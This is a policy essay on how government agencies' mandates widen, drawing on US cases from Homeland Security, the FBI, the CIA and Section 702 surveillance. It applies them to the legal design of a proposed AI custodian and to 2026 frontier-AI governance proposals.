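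Elected leaders have practical reasons to give a new task to an existing agency. A new agency needs a law, a budget, premises and staff with security clearances, and may take years to become useful, while an existing one can start almost immediately. If the public trusts the existing agency, some of that trust extends to the leader who chose it, and the choice is easier to defend if things go wrong. An agency that does its first job well is therefore more likely to be given a second, whatever its head wants. An AI custodian would be an especially attractive choice because it would have staff with rare technical skills, access to secret models and perhaps more computing power than any other public body.

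### What happened to the older duties at Homeland Security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush at first opposed creating a department of homeland security, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. The resulting department merged twenty-two agencies, including the Customs Service, the federal disaster agency and a laboratory for animal diseases, and had nearly a quarter of a million employees.

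Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that Bush reversed his position partly to avoid being on the losing side of a major issue, but mainly because the merger served domestic aims that had little to do with security. The White House promised that the reorganisation would cost nothing extra, so agencies that received security duties had to fund them by cutting existing work. If an agency that spends its whole budget of 100 on rescue, fisheries and pollution receives a security duty that costs 30, it has only 70 left for its older work, although no legislator has voted to cut it.

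Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes a bipartisan group of legislators who tried unsuccessfully to keep the Coast Guard out of the department in order to protect the service's environmental and safety work. Cohen and colleagues report that many bureau employees understood the threat to their older duties, and that some of the administration's own aides had warned that the merger posed security risks. They conclude that the merger harmed even duties plainly relevant to homeland security.

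The three scholars' account of the president's motives is less secure than their account of the effects. They infer the motive partly from choices that would otherwise look odd, such as the White House's willingness to consider moving the nuclear and aviation regulators into the department. A president who wanted to look decisive might have done the same, and they leave open how far anyone deliberately tried to weaken the older duties. But whatever Bush intended, the case counts against the view that agencies seek growth, because the plan came from the White House and the agencies received wider mandates without the money that is supposed to make such mandates attractive.

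It also shows that a principal who gives a custodian extra tasks without extra money weakens its original work, and that a principal who dislikes that work could do this on purpose. The word "creep" tends to obscure this danger.

### How Roosevelt stretched "security"

The Homeland Security merger had a precedent. In April 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt announced a Federal Security Agency to bring together half a dozen bureaus concerned with health, education and economic security. He had failed the year before to get a full Department of Public Welfare, so he used the limited reorganisation power that Congress had grudgingly granted him three weeks earlier.

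Cuéllar's *“Securing” the Nation* traces the agency's growth. By 1943 it contained the Public Health Service, the Social Security Board, the Food and Drug Administration and more than a dozen other bodies. Its staff paid pensions, screened new drugs and printed books for the blind. They also trained war workers, helped resettle Japanese Americans, and channelled White House money into secret research on biological weapons. In 1953 the agency became the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which by the 1970s accounted for nearly half of federal spending outside defence.

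On Cuéllar's reading, Roosevelt wanted more control over bureaus that Congress had designed to resist him, and he wanted to protect his domestic programmes as support for them in Congress weakened. Calling health and schooling part of the nation's security helped with both. A legislator who cared little for welfare might still vote for these programmes to keep the population fit to fight. The broad mandate also helped conceal sensitive projects, since few people would expect a welfare agency to conduct weapons research.

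In the 1930s, however, Americans readily used "security" to mean protection from poverty, as in "social security", so Roosevelt did not have to stretch the word as far as modern readers might think. The agency's mandate was also broad from the first day, so its history shows how a leader can use an elastic purpose but can't show how a narrow mandate fails. Whoever drafts a custodian's founding text will probably use phrases like "AI security" or "catastrophic risk", and a president with a struggling programme would have good reason to describe it in the same terms.

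### Who proposed it, and did the agency object?

Knowing who first proposed a new task and whether the agency resisted it helps distinguish this view from the growth-seeking one. Under either view, an agency head would be expected to accept a funded task that is close to existing work and free of rivals, so such cases don't help. The views differ on tasks that bring money but lie far from the agency's core work or require shared control, because a head who wants growth should take them while one who wants autonomy should try to get out of them.

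The FBI's first foreign spy service is a good test because its administrative files survive. In June 1940 a committee of the FBI, the State Department and the Army and Navy intelligence branches proposed a separate service for covert work abroad. Roosevelt overruled the committee by telephone and made the FBI responsible for foreign intelligence in the whole Western Hemisphere. Webb, in *The FBI and Foreign Intelligence*, went through the files and found that Hoover tried to get rid of the service three times in two years. Historians had long treated it as one of Hoover's power grabs.

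In the spring of 1941 Hoover recommended transferring the service to the Navy or the Army, and that summer the FBI offered the Navy all the work in Mexico. Hoover told his deputy to get something in writing, but the head of naval intelligence refused. Hoover then told the attorney general that he had "absolutely no objection" to the service going to William Donovan, whose organisation later grew into the wartime Office of Strategic Services. The State Department had already opposed such a transfer because the FBI was doing the job so well, and a meeting in January 1942 left the service with the FBI. When the Army set up a competing network that summer, Hoover offered to withdraw from Latin America altogether, but he got the overlap cleared up and the FBI kept the job.

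Throughout this period Hoover also fought anyone who tried to take over only part of the work. Earlier historians attributed those fights to greed. Webb thinks Hoover wanted all of the authority or none, because if two agencies shared the work, each could blame the other for a failure. This reasoning is very close to Wilson's rule about joint ventures.

The service's agents went on to locate 24 secret radio stations and largely stop the smuggling of Colombian platinum to Germany. In December 1944 Hoover proposed a worldwide service run by the FBI, and in August 1945 he pressed the idea on the attorney general while insisting that he did not seek the responsibility. President Harry Truman turned him down. In *No Gestapo*, Blain (2021) attributes the defeat to Truman's resistance, the number of rival agencies and officials' fear of creating an American secret police.

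Each view fits part of the story. The president gave the agency the task against its wishes, but after five years, the staff, methods and success it had gained made the agency's head want more. One unusual director is weak evidence for a general rule. But if this sequence is common, a principal who widens a mandate once may also create pressure from within the agency to widen it again, and early reluctance among a custodian's staff would do little to prevent later widening.

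The record of who proposed what can also mislead. Agency heads talk often with the leaders they answer to, and a legislator's bill may have begun as an official's suggestion. Hoover visited the president privately to promote his plans. In August 1936 Roosevelt asked him for a broad picture of communism and fascism in the United States, which took the FBI back into political intelligence after years under orders to avoid it. The main account of that conversation is Hoover's own memorandum. A leader may also propose something without any lobbying because he knows the agency would like it.

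Accounts of Hoover differ for the same reason. Persuasion's *The Two Faces of J. Edgar Hoover* argues that in some of his worst enterprises he was following the wishes, and often the orders, of his superiors. But in a letter reproduced in *America's Unchecked Security State* (2025), Truman told his wife that Hoover would "give his right eye" to take over from the Secret Service. Both may be right, since guarding presidents is prestigious and much closer to the FBI's core work than spying in Guatemala.

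Objections are better evidence when the objector stands to lose something by making them. Hoover risked nothing by claiming in 1945 that he sought nothing, but he would have lost the work in Mexico if the Navy had accepted his 1941 offer to hand it over. Successful refusals, though, seldom leave a trace in an agency's mandate. A survey of tasks agencies took on will therefore miss many of the ones they refused, and make agencies seem more eager for new work than they are.

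### When widening is adaptation

If elected leaders do most of the widening, it may not be a fault, because dangers change. The FBI investigated an average of 35 espionage cases a year before 1938, and 634 in 1938 itself. If the government had refused to expand its work against spies because an older mandate didn't mention them, it would have failed to protect its people, which is what they most expect of it. On this argument, what critics call "mission creep" is often a legislature doing its job. A mandate that nobody may change would also hold today's voters to an earlier generation's view of what to fear.

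The argument is strong when leaders are open about what they are doing, but the cases here only partly meet that condition. Roosevelt's spy service ran for eighteen months on the authority of a telephone call. Congress debated the Department of Homeland Security in public, but voters who wanted better protection from terrorists had not clearly agreed to less protection for the sea. The public knew about the Federal Security Agency but not about its weapons research, so accepting the agency did not mean accepting that research.

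Even if legislators vote openly on each addition to an agency's mandate, and each addition is reasonable at the time, the result can be an agency that no earlier legislature would have agreed to create. This matters more for an AI custodian than for a pension office, because a later leader would inherit control of the most powerful AI systems along with any other powers the custodian had gained.

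### What this means for designing a custodian

Many familiar safeguards, such as budget caps, term limits for directors and bans on lobbying by officials, aim at an agency's staff. They do little if the principal is the one widening the mandate. A custodian with unambitious managers would still receive a second task, as the Social Security Administration did. The limits would have to bind the principal, for instance by requiring a larger majority to add a task than to run the agency, or by funding each new task separately so that nobody can use it to take money from the first.

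It may also help to give other agencies the tasks that leaders would be tempted to assign to the custodian. Roosevelt turned to the FBI when no civilian foreign intelligence service existed, and Truman could refuse Hoover more easily because rivals were available. A government with a competent ordinary regulator for AI in schools, hiring and medicine would have less reason to ask the custodian to do that work.

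A director who is reluctant to take on new tasks could help keep the custodian's mandate narrow. The law could require the director to publish an opinion on every proposed new task, including what it would take away from existing work. Hoover's objections stayed in confidential files for decades and did not slow Roosevelt down.

Wilson doubted that reformers could change agencies much by redesigning them. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), the political scientist John DiIulio recalls Wilson's attack on the "top-down" view, which assumes that leaders can choose what agencies do. In one of Wilson's examples, workplace safety inspectors wrote up trivial violations that were easy to prove and neglected health hazards that were hard to measure. A custodian's staff might likewise ignore a duty they disliked. That would slow the widening in practice, but a later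 director could still use the legal power.

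## The case that law can hold a mandate narrow

Wilson thought reformers could do little by redesigning an agency, but other American political scientists and economists thought design was the best tool elected leaders had. In their view, a mandate widens because somebody drafted it loosely or because nobody checks what the agency does with it, and legislators can fix both. Ambitious directors and presidents with favourite projects would remain, but the law would leave them less room to widen the mandate.

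### Procedures as a form of control

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use procedural rules, such as whom an agency must consult and who must prove what, to steer decisions they will never have time to read. US law, for example, made drug companies prove that a new medicine was safe and effective before they could sell it. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law instead made the environmental regulator prove the danger, and the regulator restricted very few. A legislature that wanted a narrow AI custodian could likewise make the custodian prove, in writing, that a system was dangerous before restricting it.

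Two years later, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* explained why it works badly for legislators to wait and overrule an agency after it strays. Overruling the agency takes a new law, and by then the agency has changed the status quo from which everyone bargains.

Suppose the House would like a custodian to cover 15 companies, the Senate 20 and the president 60, and they settle on 25. The custodian then reads its statute to cover 50. Both chambers want to return to 25, but the president prefers 50 and vetoes the bill. Unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto, the custodian continues to cover 50. If it instead goes to 80, all three want to lower the number, but the president will accept only a number at least as close to 60 as 80 is. The new law will therefore cover at least 40 companies rather than the original 25, even though nobody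 has changed their mind.

The model has only one round, but a real agency returns to the legislature every year for money, which gives it a reason not to provoke anyone. The evidence for the wider theory is also mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested whether public comment rules tilted a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors towards the groups that legislators favoured, and the results contradicted the theory.

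### Patrols and alarms

Legislators also need to find out what an agency is doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through hearings and audits, which takes a lot of their time. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make it easy for the people an agency affects to complain, and wait for complaints.

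Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) point out in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* that if alarms work perfectly, they never ring, because the agency behaves. But they may also stay silent when an agency ignores Congress altogether. A lack of visible oversight therefore doesn't show whether anyone is in control.

Alarms that rely on complaints detect some kinds of widening better than others. A company will complain within hours if a custodian reinterprets its statute to cover the company's main product, but people probably won't complain if the custodian puts their records to a new use, because they won't know about it.

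### The next coalition

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied in 1989 that controlling the agency solves only half the problem. McCubbins and his colleagues worried about bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from what its creators wanted. Horn and Shepsle added coalitional drift, in which the creators lose power and their successors want something else. Tight control can't prevent this, because the successors inherit the controls. If a legislature lets the president dismiss a custodian's director at will and renews the custodian's budget every year, the custodian will probably obey them, but after the next election it will obey their successors, even if the statute hasn't changed.

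Horn, in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), describes legislators trying to protect a deal from both the agency and later legislatures. The two aims conflict because fixed terms and guaranteed funding, which protect an agency from later politicians, also shield it from those who want to stop it straying. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, adds that insulating policy from elected leaders makes it less legitimate. He prefers to make a leader depend on people with more to lose, as in his parable of an old farmer who is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs but needs help from the son who will inherit the farm.

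Widening by law is the hardest kind to block. An ordinary statute can require a larger majority for new tasks, but a later legislature can usually repeal that requirement by a simple majority. A constitution or treaty would be more secure, but any mistake in it would also be harder to correct.

### Drafting devices and how they fail

An agency can't easily widen its mandate by interpretation when that mandate is a closed list that only the legislature can amend. But the list goes out of date if circumstances change and nobody updates it, a problem Galvin and Hacker (2020) call "policy drift" in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered AI models above a threshold of training computation. Within weeks of the veto, people were using OpenAI's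 o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Letting the regulator update the threshold would help, but it would also give the agency back the choice that the closed list took away. A compromise would let the agency add an item for six months, after which it would drop off unless the legislature voted to keep it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, for instance companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. A spending threshold should last longer than one based on a model's technical features. But they also want regulators to consider a developer's activities as a whole, which gives an agency reason to look well beyond the developer's dangerous models.

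An express prohibition stops an agency from reading a particular power into its mandate, as when Congress denied the CIA police powers in 1947. It covers only what the drafters foresaw, and a lawyer can argue that anything they left out is lawful. Leaders can also get round it by using a different law. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) points out that ten days later the same administration used export law to require a licence before any foreigner could use two models made by Anthropic. To prevent this, the statute containing the prohibition would have to be the government's only source of power over the subject.

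Sunset clauses work against all three routes, because legislators have to review what a power has become before they extend it. But renewal can become routine, as critics say it has for Section 702, a US surveillance power. Governments can also drop the time limit, as they eventually did for the world's anti-money-laundering standard-setter. A sunset on an AI custodian's whole mandate would be an especially weak threat, because if the custodian held the world's most dangerous systems, no legislature would dare let its powers lapse, and its staff would know that. The threat would be believable if each added task had a sunset and the core powers were permanent.

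A ban on reusing data is meant to keep a mandate from widening as an agency finds new uses for the data it holds. The ban is hard to enforce because reuse leaves few outward signs, and it doesn't cover data that the agency gets elsewhere. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls for closing the "data broker loophole", through which US agencies buy information that Americans have shared with private companies. For an AI custodian, the safer rule would be to delete test results and company secrets once they have served their purpose.

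Separating the body that inspects from the body that enforces makes it harder to widen a mandate by interpretation, because an official who wants to stretch a power needs findings from people who gain nothing by it. In American aviation, one agency investigates crashes and another makes the rules. Rasser wants Congress to treat evaluating AI models and acting on the results as separate problems, although the agency he proposes would do some of both, with outside experts validating its findings. Separation fails if one leader can dismiss the heads of both bodies. It also slows the response to an emergency, and it lets each body blame the other, which Hoover feared would come of sharing his spy service.

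The last drafting device is a budget tied to the task. If the law lets a custodian spend money only on testing for listed dangers, a president can't quietly turn its staff to other work. In practice, though, the same engineers and computers can serve several purposes, and accountants can describe the work in more than one way. A budget can also be too small for the original task. Rasser puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, at roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total since 2024, and argues that it can't do the job he has in mind. A leader who finds the narrow body too weak to help will probably turn to a broader power.

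### What American courts will stop

Court review works mainly against agencies widening their mandates by interpretation, and the US Supreme Court has recently made it stricter. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency had read "system" to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables across the whole grid. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

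In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

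Both rulings leave gaps. The major questions doctrine applies to large expansions of an agency's power, while mission creep often happens in steps too small to trigger it. *Loper Bright* still lets Congress openly give an agency discretion, so a statute allowing a custodian to take "appropriate" measures could leave judges with little to enforce. Courts are also slow. Seven years passed between the EPA's rule and the Court's judgment, although the justices had put the rule on hold in 2016.

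Courts review national security powers less often. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the act's provisions on judicial review. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Court said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters unless Congress has provided otherwise. People also need to show harm before they can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls lost because they couldn't show that it was doing so or certainly would.

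It is unclear whether the major questions doctrine applies to security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never used it in that field. But Rasser calls the doctrine central to the February 2026 decision that struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and one of Anthropic's customers has since invoked it against the export order. Drafters of a custodian's statute needn't wait for an answer, because *Egan* leaves Congress free to provide for review. The statute could name who may sue and let judges see classified evidence.

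### Calls for a bounded power over AI

Several writers asked Congress for a law of this kind in 2026. In an essay published two days before the export order, Amodei called for outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and with protections against favouritism.

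The list is broader than it looks, because the fourth danger, automated research, draws on ordinary skill at coding and science. Amodei also expects that the government may soon need stronger powers, and he wants to lay the foundations for them now. In effect, he is proposing a narrow mandate and predicting that the legislature will widen it. He objected to acting earlier because he thought rigid rules go wrong. He writes that under a fixed list of safety requirements, a company may spend 95 per cent of its effort on items that turn out to matter little.

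Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, would give the government about as much power but require it to follow more procedure. A new agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency could conduct a 72-hour review and issue a temporary order, which would lapse if it missed its deadline for written findings. Remedies would range from a software patch to an emergency shutdown, and the government would carry the burden of proof. Rasser also wants fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, and a sunset clause.

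In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public notice or comment. He wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off, but he leaves open whether the government should license models at all.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes requiring approval before an AI model is released. He expects any body with that power to punish companies that politicians dislike. Yet he considers the White House's improvised approach worse in some ways than an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which would at least have to give reasons that others could challenge. He wants a statute that applies only to significant risks and subjects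 regulators to checks.

Rasser and Londoño therefore agree on the problem but disagree about whether a permanent gate on releases is the right remedy. Rasser argues that a statutory agency carries strictly less risk of capture than a system in which one company's chief executive can phone a cabinet secretary. That seems too strong. An improvised order affects one company at a time, while a permanent gate gives officials some leverage over every company at every release. Rasser's deadlines and written findings would limit that leverage, but only if somebody enforced them.

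Others think that asking for any such power invites more of it than the asker wants. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposed the export order but said Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" by inviting controls. None of the four proposals includes a clause replacing the older powers with the new statute, so a president who found the statute's limits inconvenient could return to the older, unbounded law.

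### Who would do the watching

These designs depend on legislators who read the reports and answer the alarms. Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), found that legislators had little reason to do so for intelligence work. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Banking Committee.

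Zegart attributes weak oversight of intelligence to electoral incentives. A senator from Iowa has to understand farming, because farmers there are numerous, organised and happy to supply information. Intelligence has no comparable constituency. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. House rules also move members off the committee after four terms, when they may only recently have learned the subject. In an interview with Good Authority, Zegart recalled a former CIA director's remark that nobody ever gets a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committees. She acknowledges that counting hearings misses both private calls and the plans that officials dropped because they feared a hearing. But nearly all of the more than eighty officials, legislators and staff she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

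Unlike spy agencies, an AI custodian would face a rich industry with strong reasons to complain about it. The companies would object loudly to any widening that cost them money, but they would have less reason to object if the custodian began passing information about their users to the police, or took on a task that mainly burdened smaller competitors. Adding oversight committees might not fill this gap. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that when an agency has many overseers, each leaves the work to the others, and the agency takes its requests to whichever is most likely to agree.

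## Intelligence agencies: whether broad wording or existing capability does the widening

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency one very loose clause and one firm ban. In 2008 it passed a much tighter law for intercepting foreigners' messages and had a court check the procedures. Both mandates widened. The CIA's did so in large part through how officials interpreted a few words. The 2008 law gave the government a large store of messages, which the FBI found useful for investigating people the law did not allow anyone to target.

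### From "other functions and duties" to covert action

Section 102 of the *National Security Act of 1947* made the CIA responsible for coordinating and evaluating intelligence that other departments collected. It also allowed the agency to perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence affecting the national security" as the National Security Council might direct. The council consists of the president and senior cabinet members, so the president's officials could add tasks without going back to Congress. Because legislators feared a secret police, a proviso denied the agency any "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal-security functions".

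Both phrases predate the 1947 Act. They appear in almost the same form in a directive that Truman issued in January 1946, and they go back to a plan that William Donovan, the wartime spy chief, who hoped to run the new agency, sent to Roosevelt in November 1944. Donovan also listed "subversive operations abroad" among the agency's functions. Congress left that function out of the Act, but officials soon used the Act's loosest clause, which came from Donovan's plan, to justify such operations.

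A week after the CIA opened, its general counsel, Lawrence Houston, advised the director on whether the agency could spread secret propaganda or support sabotage and guerrillas. Houston thought that the clause, read on its own, could mean almost anything. But he had read the congressional debates and found no sign that legislators had subversion or sabotage in mind. He called such work an unwarranted extension of the agency's functions and thought the director would have to ask Congress first.

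The pressure to go ahead came from officials at the State Department and in the military, who wanted to answer Soviet propaganda, especially in Italy, where the Communists had a chance of winning the 1948 election. In November 1947 Truman gave the job of secret propaganda to the State Department. George Marshall, the secretary of state, objected that exposure would discredit American diplomacy, and in December the National Security Council's directive NSC 4-A made the CIA's director responsible for covert psychological operations instead. The CIA was attractive partly because it already had money it could spend without public accounts.

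Six months later the diplomat George Kennan and his colleagues at the State Department wanted a more ambitious programme under their own guidance. NSC 10/2, of June 1948, extended the work to economic warfare, sabotage, demolition and help for underground resistance movements, provided that the government could plausibly deny responsibility. It placed a new office inside the CIA, with policy guidance from the State and Defense departments. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, disliked the arrangement so much that he suggested letting the State Department run the whole programme without the agency. He failed, as Hoover had when he tried to give away his Latin American spy service.

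Once the office existed, its staff wanted more to do. The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that Frank Church led into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, traced the office's growth. In 1949 it had 302 staff and a budget of $4.7 million. By 1952 it had 2,812 staff, another 3,142 people on contract overseas, and a budget of $82 million. The Korean War and demands from policymakers explain much of this growth. But the committee also found that officers judged one another by the number and importance of the projects they started, so divisions competed to start more. Kennan told the committee that he had imagined a small facility for occasional use, and that it had not worked out that way at all.

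A closed list of functions might not have prevented covert action. Houston later advised that the agency could carry it out if the president ordered it and Congress supplied the money. That argument relies on the president's power over foreign policy at least as much as on the clause. Truman could also have asked Congress for the authority, and it might well have agreed, since in the spring of 1948 it was voting billions of dollars for the Marshall Plan, partly to contain communism. Because of the clause, he didn't have to ask, and the United States began secret sabotage and subversion in peacetime without a public debate or a recorded vote on whether it should.

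### An express ban that failed

The proviso against internal-security functions was about as clear as a drafter could make it, and CIA staff broke it for twenty years.

In 1952 the CIA's Soviet division and Office of Security arranged with the Post Office to copy the outsides of letters passing through New York to and from the Soviet Union. By 1953 they were opening some of the letters. According to the Church Committee, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973 and built a computerised index of almost 1.5 million names. The FBI found out about the programme in 1958 while planning a similar one. The CIA offered to share the results, and over the years the FBI received copies of more than 57,000 items, including letters of Americans whose politics interested it.

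Loose wording can't explain the mail opening. CIA staff acknowledged in a 1962 memorandum that federal statutes ruled out "any legal excuse" for it, and discussed how to deny it if it was discovered. They also had access to a mail room and good reason to think that nobody would find out. The committee found no clear evidence that any president had authorised the programme, so this is one of the better examples of an agency widening its work on its own initiative.

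Operation CHAOS, by contrast, began with pressure from the White House. President Lyndon Johnson suspected that foreign governments were directing the movement against the Vietnam War, and Richard Helms, the CIA's director, set up the operation in August 1967 to find out. The agency reported little sign of foreign control, but Johnson and then Richard Nixon wanted it to look harder. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups, and had indexed around 300,000 names. In 1969 Helms sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a study of student unrest and warned him that part of it lay outside the agency's charter.

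Defenders of CHAOS could say that looking for foreign agents is counterintelligence, which was the CIA's job. But nobody can tell whether a foreign government controls a protest group without examining the group. The 1947 Act also made the director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the agency's security office relied on that duty when it sent informants into protest groups in Washington. The ban therefore overlapped with permitted work, and officials who wanted to break it could describe what they were doing as permitted.

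Executive branch officials, not Congress or a court, stopped both programmes. In 1973 William Cotter, the chief postal inspector and a former CIA officer, refused to let the mail opening continue without approval from higher up, and the CIA suspended it. William Colby, by then the CIA's director, ended CHAOS in March 1974, after some of the agency's staff objected. The New York Times reported on the domestic spying that December, and the Senate set up the Church Committee a month later.

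### What survived from the reforms of the 1970s

Congress responded first with the Hughes–Ryan amendment of December 1974, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president found each operation important to national security and reported it to congressional committees. In 1976 President Gerald Ford banned assassination and restricted domestic spying by executive order, and Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines requiring the FBI to have specific facts before opening a full investigation of a domestic group. The two chambers created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, then required court orders for national security wiretaps inside the country and created a special court to issue and oversee these orders (CNN, *Spy Court Fast Facts*, 2026).

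The new institutions have lasted better than the thresholds they enforced. The committees and the court still exist, and a 1991 law requires the president to put each approval of covert action in writing. But attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Courts had generally read FISA to require that foreign intelligence be the primary purpose of a wiretap, but since the Patriot Act of 2001 it has only had to be a "significant purpose".

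Congress also left the "other functions and duties" clause in the statute, although the president or the director of national intelligence now gives the orders. It set procedures for the covert action that officials had already carried out under the clause, making it lawful and supervised. Some people had hoped that exposure would return the CIA to coordinating intelligence, but it did not. Truman neither signed for secret operations nor told members of Congress about them, but a president who orders one today has to sign for it and tell some members.

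### A store of foreigners' messages

By 2001 an email between two foreigners might pass through an American company's computers, and FISA could require an individual court order to collect it there. After the September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping service, to collect some messages without such orders. Accounts differ on who wanted this. In an essay, the American Civil Liberties Union treats bureaucracies as organisms that seek to expand, and its examples include the FBI and the NSA pushing for new surveillance laws. But the NSA's inspector general reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney's office first asked whether the agency could do more. The NSA's director said he couldn't under existing law, and the White House asked what he would do if he had more power.

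The New York Times exposed the programme in 2005. Congress gave part of it a legal basis, first in a temporary law and then in 2008 with Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 clearly limits who can be targeted and for what purpose. The target must be a foreigner who reasonably appears to be abroad and is likely to have foreign intelligence. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of information they want, such as information about terrorism or weapons proliferation. The surveillance court reviews those certifications and the rules for handling the data, but it doesn't approve individual targets. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

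Americans' messages enter the database when they correspond with foreigners whom the NSA targets. Suppose the NSA selects the email address of an arms buyer in Istanbul. An American email company has to hand over the buyer's messages, including one from an exporter in Chicago. Officials call the collection of the exporter's message "incidental." Months later, an FBI agent investigating the exporter searches the database for the exporter's address and finds the message. The FBI would normally have needed a judge to find probable cause before it could read the exporter's email directly, but it did not need that finding to search messages the government already held.

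The government argues that such a search collects nothing new. It can show an agent that a suspicious traveller merely shares a name with a terrorist, or that foreign hackers are targeting an American company. Critics reply that a power aimed at foreigners has become a way to read Americans' messages without a warrant. The surveillance court has repeatedly approved the FBI's search rules, but in a decision released in January 2025 a federal judge in New York held that such searches generally need a warrant.

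Whether the searches count as mission creep depends on the starting point. The FBI could already search FISA collections before 2008, and Congress did not forbid it to search the new one, so a lawyer could say that the mandate never changed. Koops's test is whether anyone recognised and debated a change in the system's character. By that test, the case for calling the searches mission creep is stronger, because most voters knew nothing about them until several years later.

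### Why the FBI's searches rose and fell

The FBI's counting year runs from December to November. The figures below count each search term concerning an American once per year, however often agents used it.

| Year to 30 November | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first official count for 2021, which included repeated searches, was about 3.4 million. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022, which recalculated the earlier figures, one investigation caused most of the 2021 increase. Foreign hackers had tried to break into important US infrastructure, and the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims in large batches. The counting method inflates such figures. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI's system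 counts all 50.

Agents also searched for people who weren't hackers' victims. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described searches for 133 people arrested during the protests and unrest of 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the donor search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to meet the rules. CyberScoop reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said he was the unnamed legislator described in another declassified report as the subject of searches.

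The fall began in mid-2021, when the FBI changed its search software. Agents searching several databases at once had been searching the Section 702 data by default, sometimes without realising it. After the change, they had to choose to include those data. The FBI also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. It then introduced new guidance and compulsory training, and in March 2022 added extra approvals for searches involving politicians or journalists. The number of search terms fell by 96 per cent in one year, without any amendment to the statute and while the store of data was still growing.

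This suggests that agents ran many of the earlier searches out of habit rather than need. They searched the data because the system made it easy, and many stopped when it took an extra step. The surveillance court also deserves some credit. It had required regular reports on the searches since 2020, so judges were examining the FBI's record while it changed its system. LaHood and Mike Turner, who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, responded to the lower figures by insisting that Congress write the reforms into law. They had a point, since the FBI could later reverse the changes it had made.

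Congress did so in April 2024. Agents must now write down a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before each search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search. ODNI attributes the further fall partly to staff being cautious about the new rules. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that 98.9 per cent of reviewed FBI searches complied with the rules. Of the 7,413 terms in 2025, about 3,900 related to targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and 786 were meant mainly to protect the person searched for.

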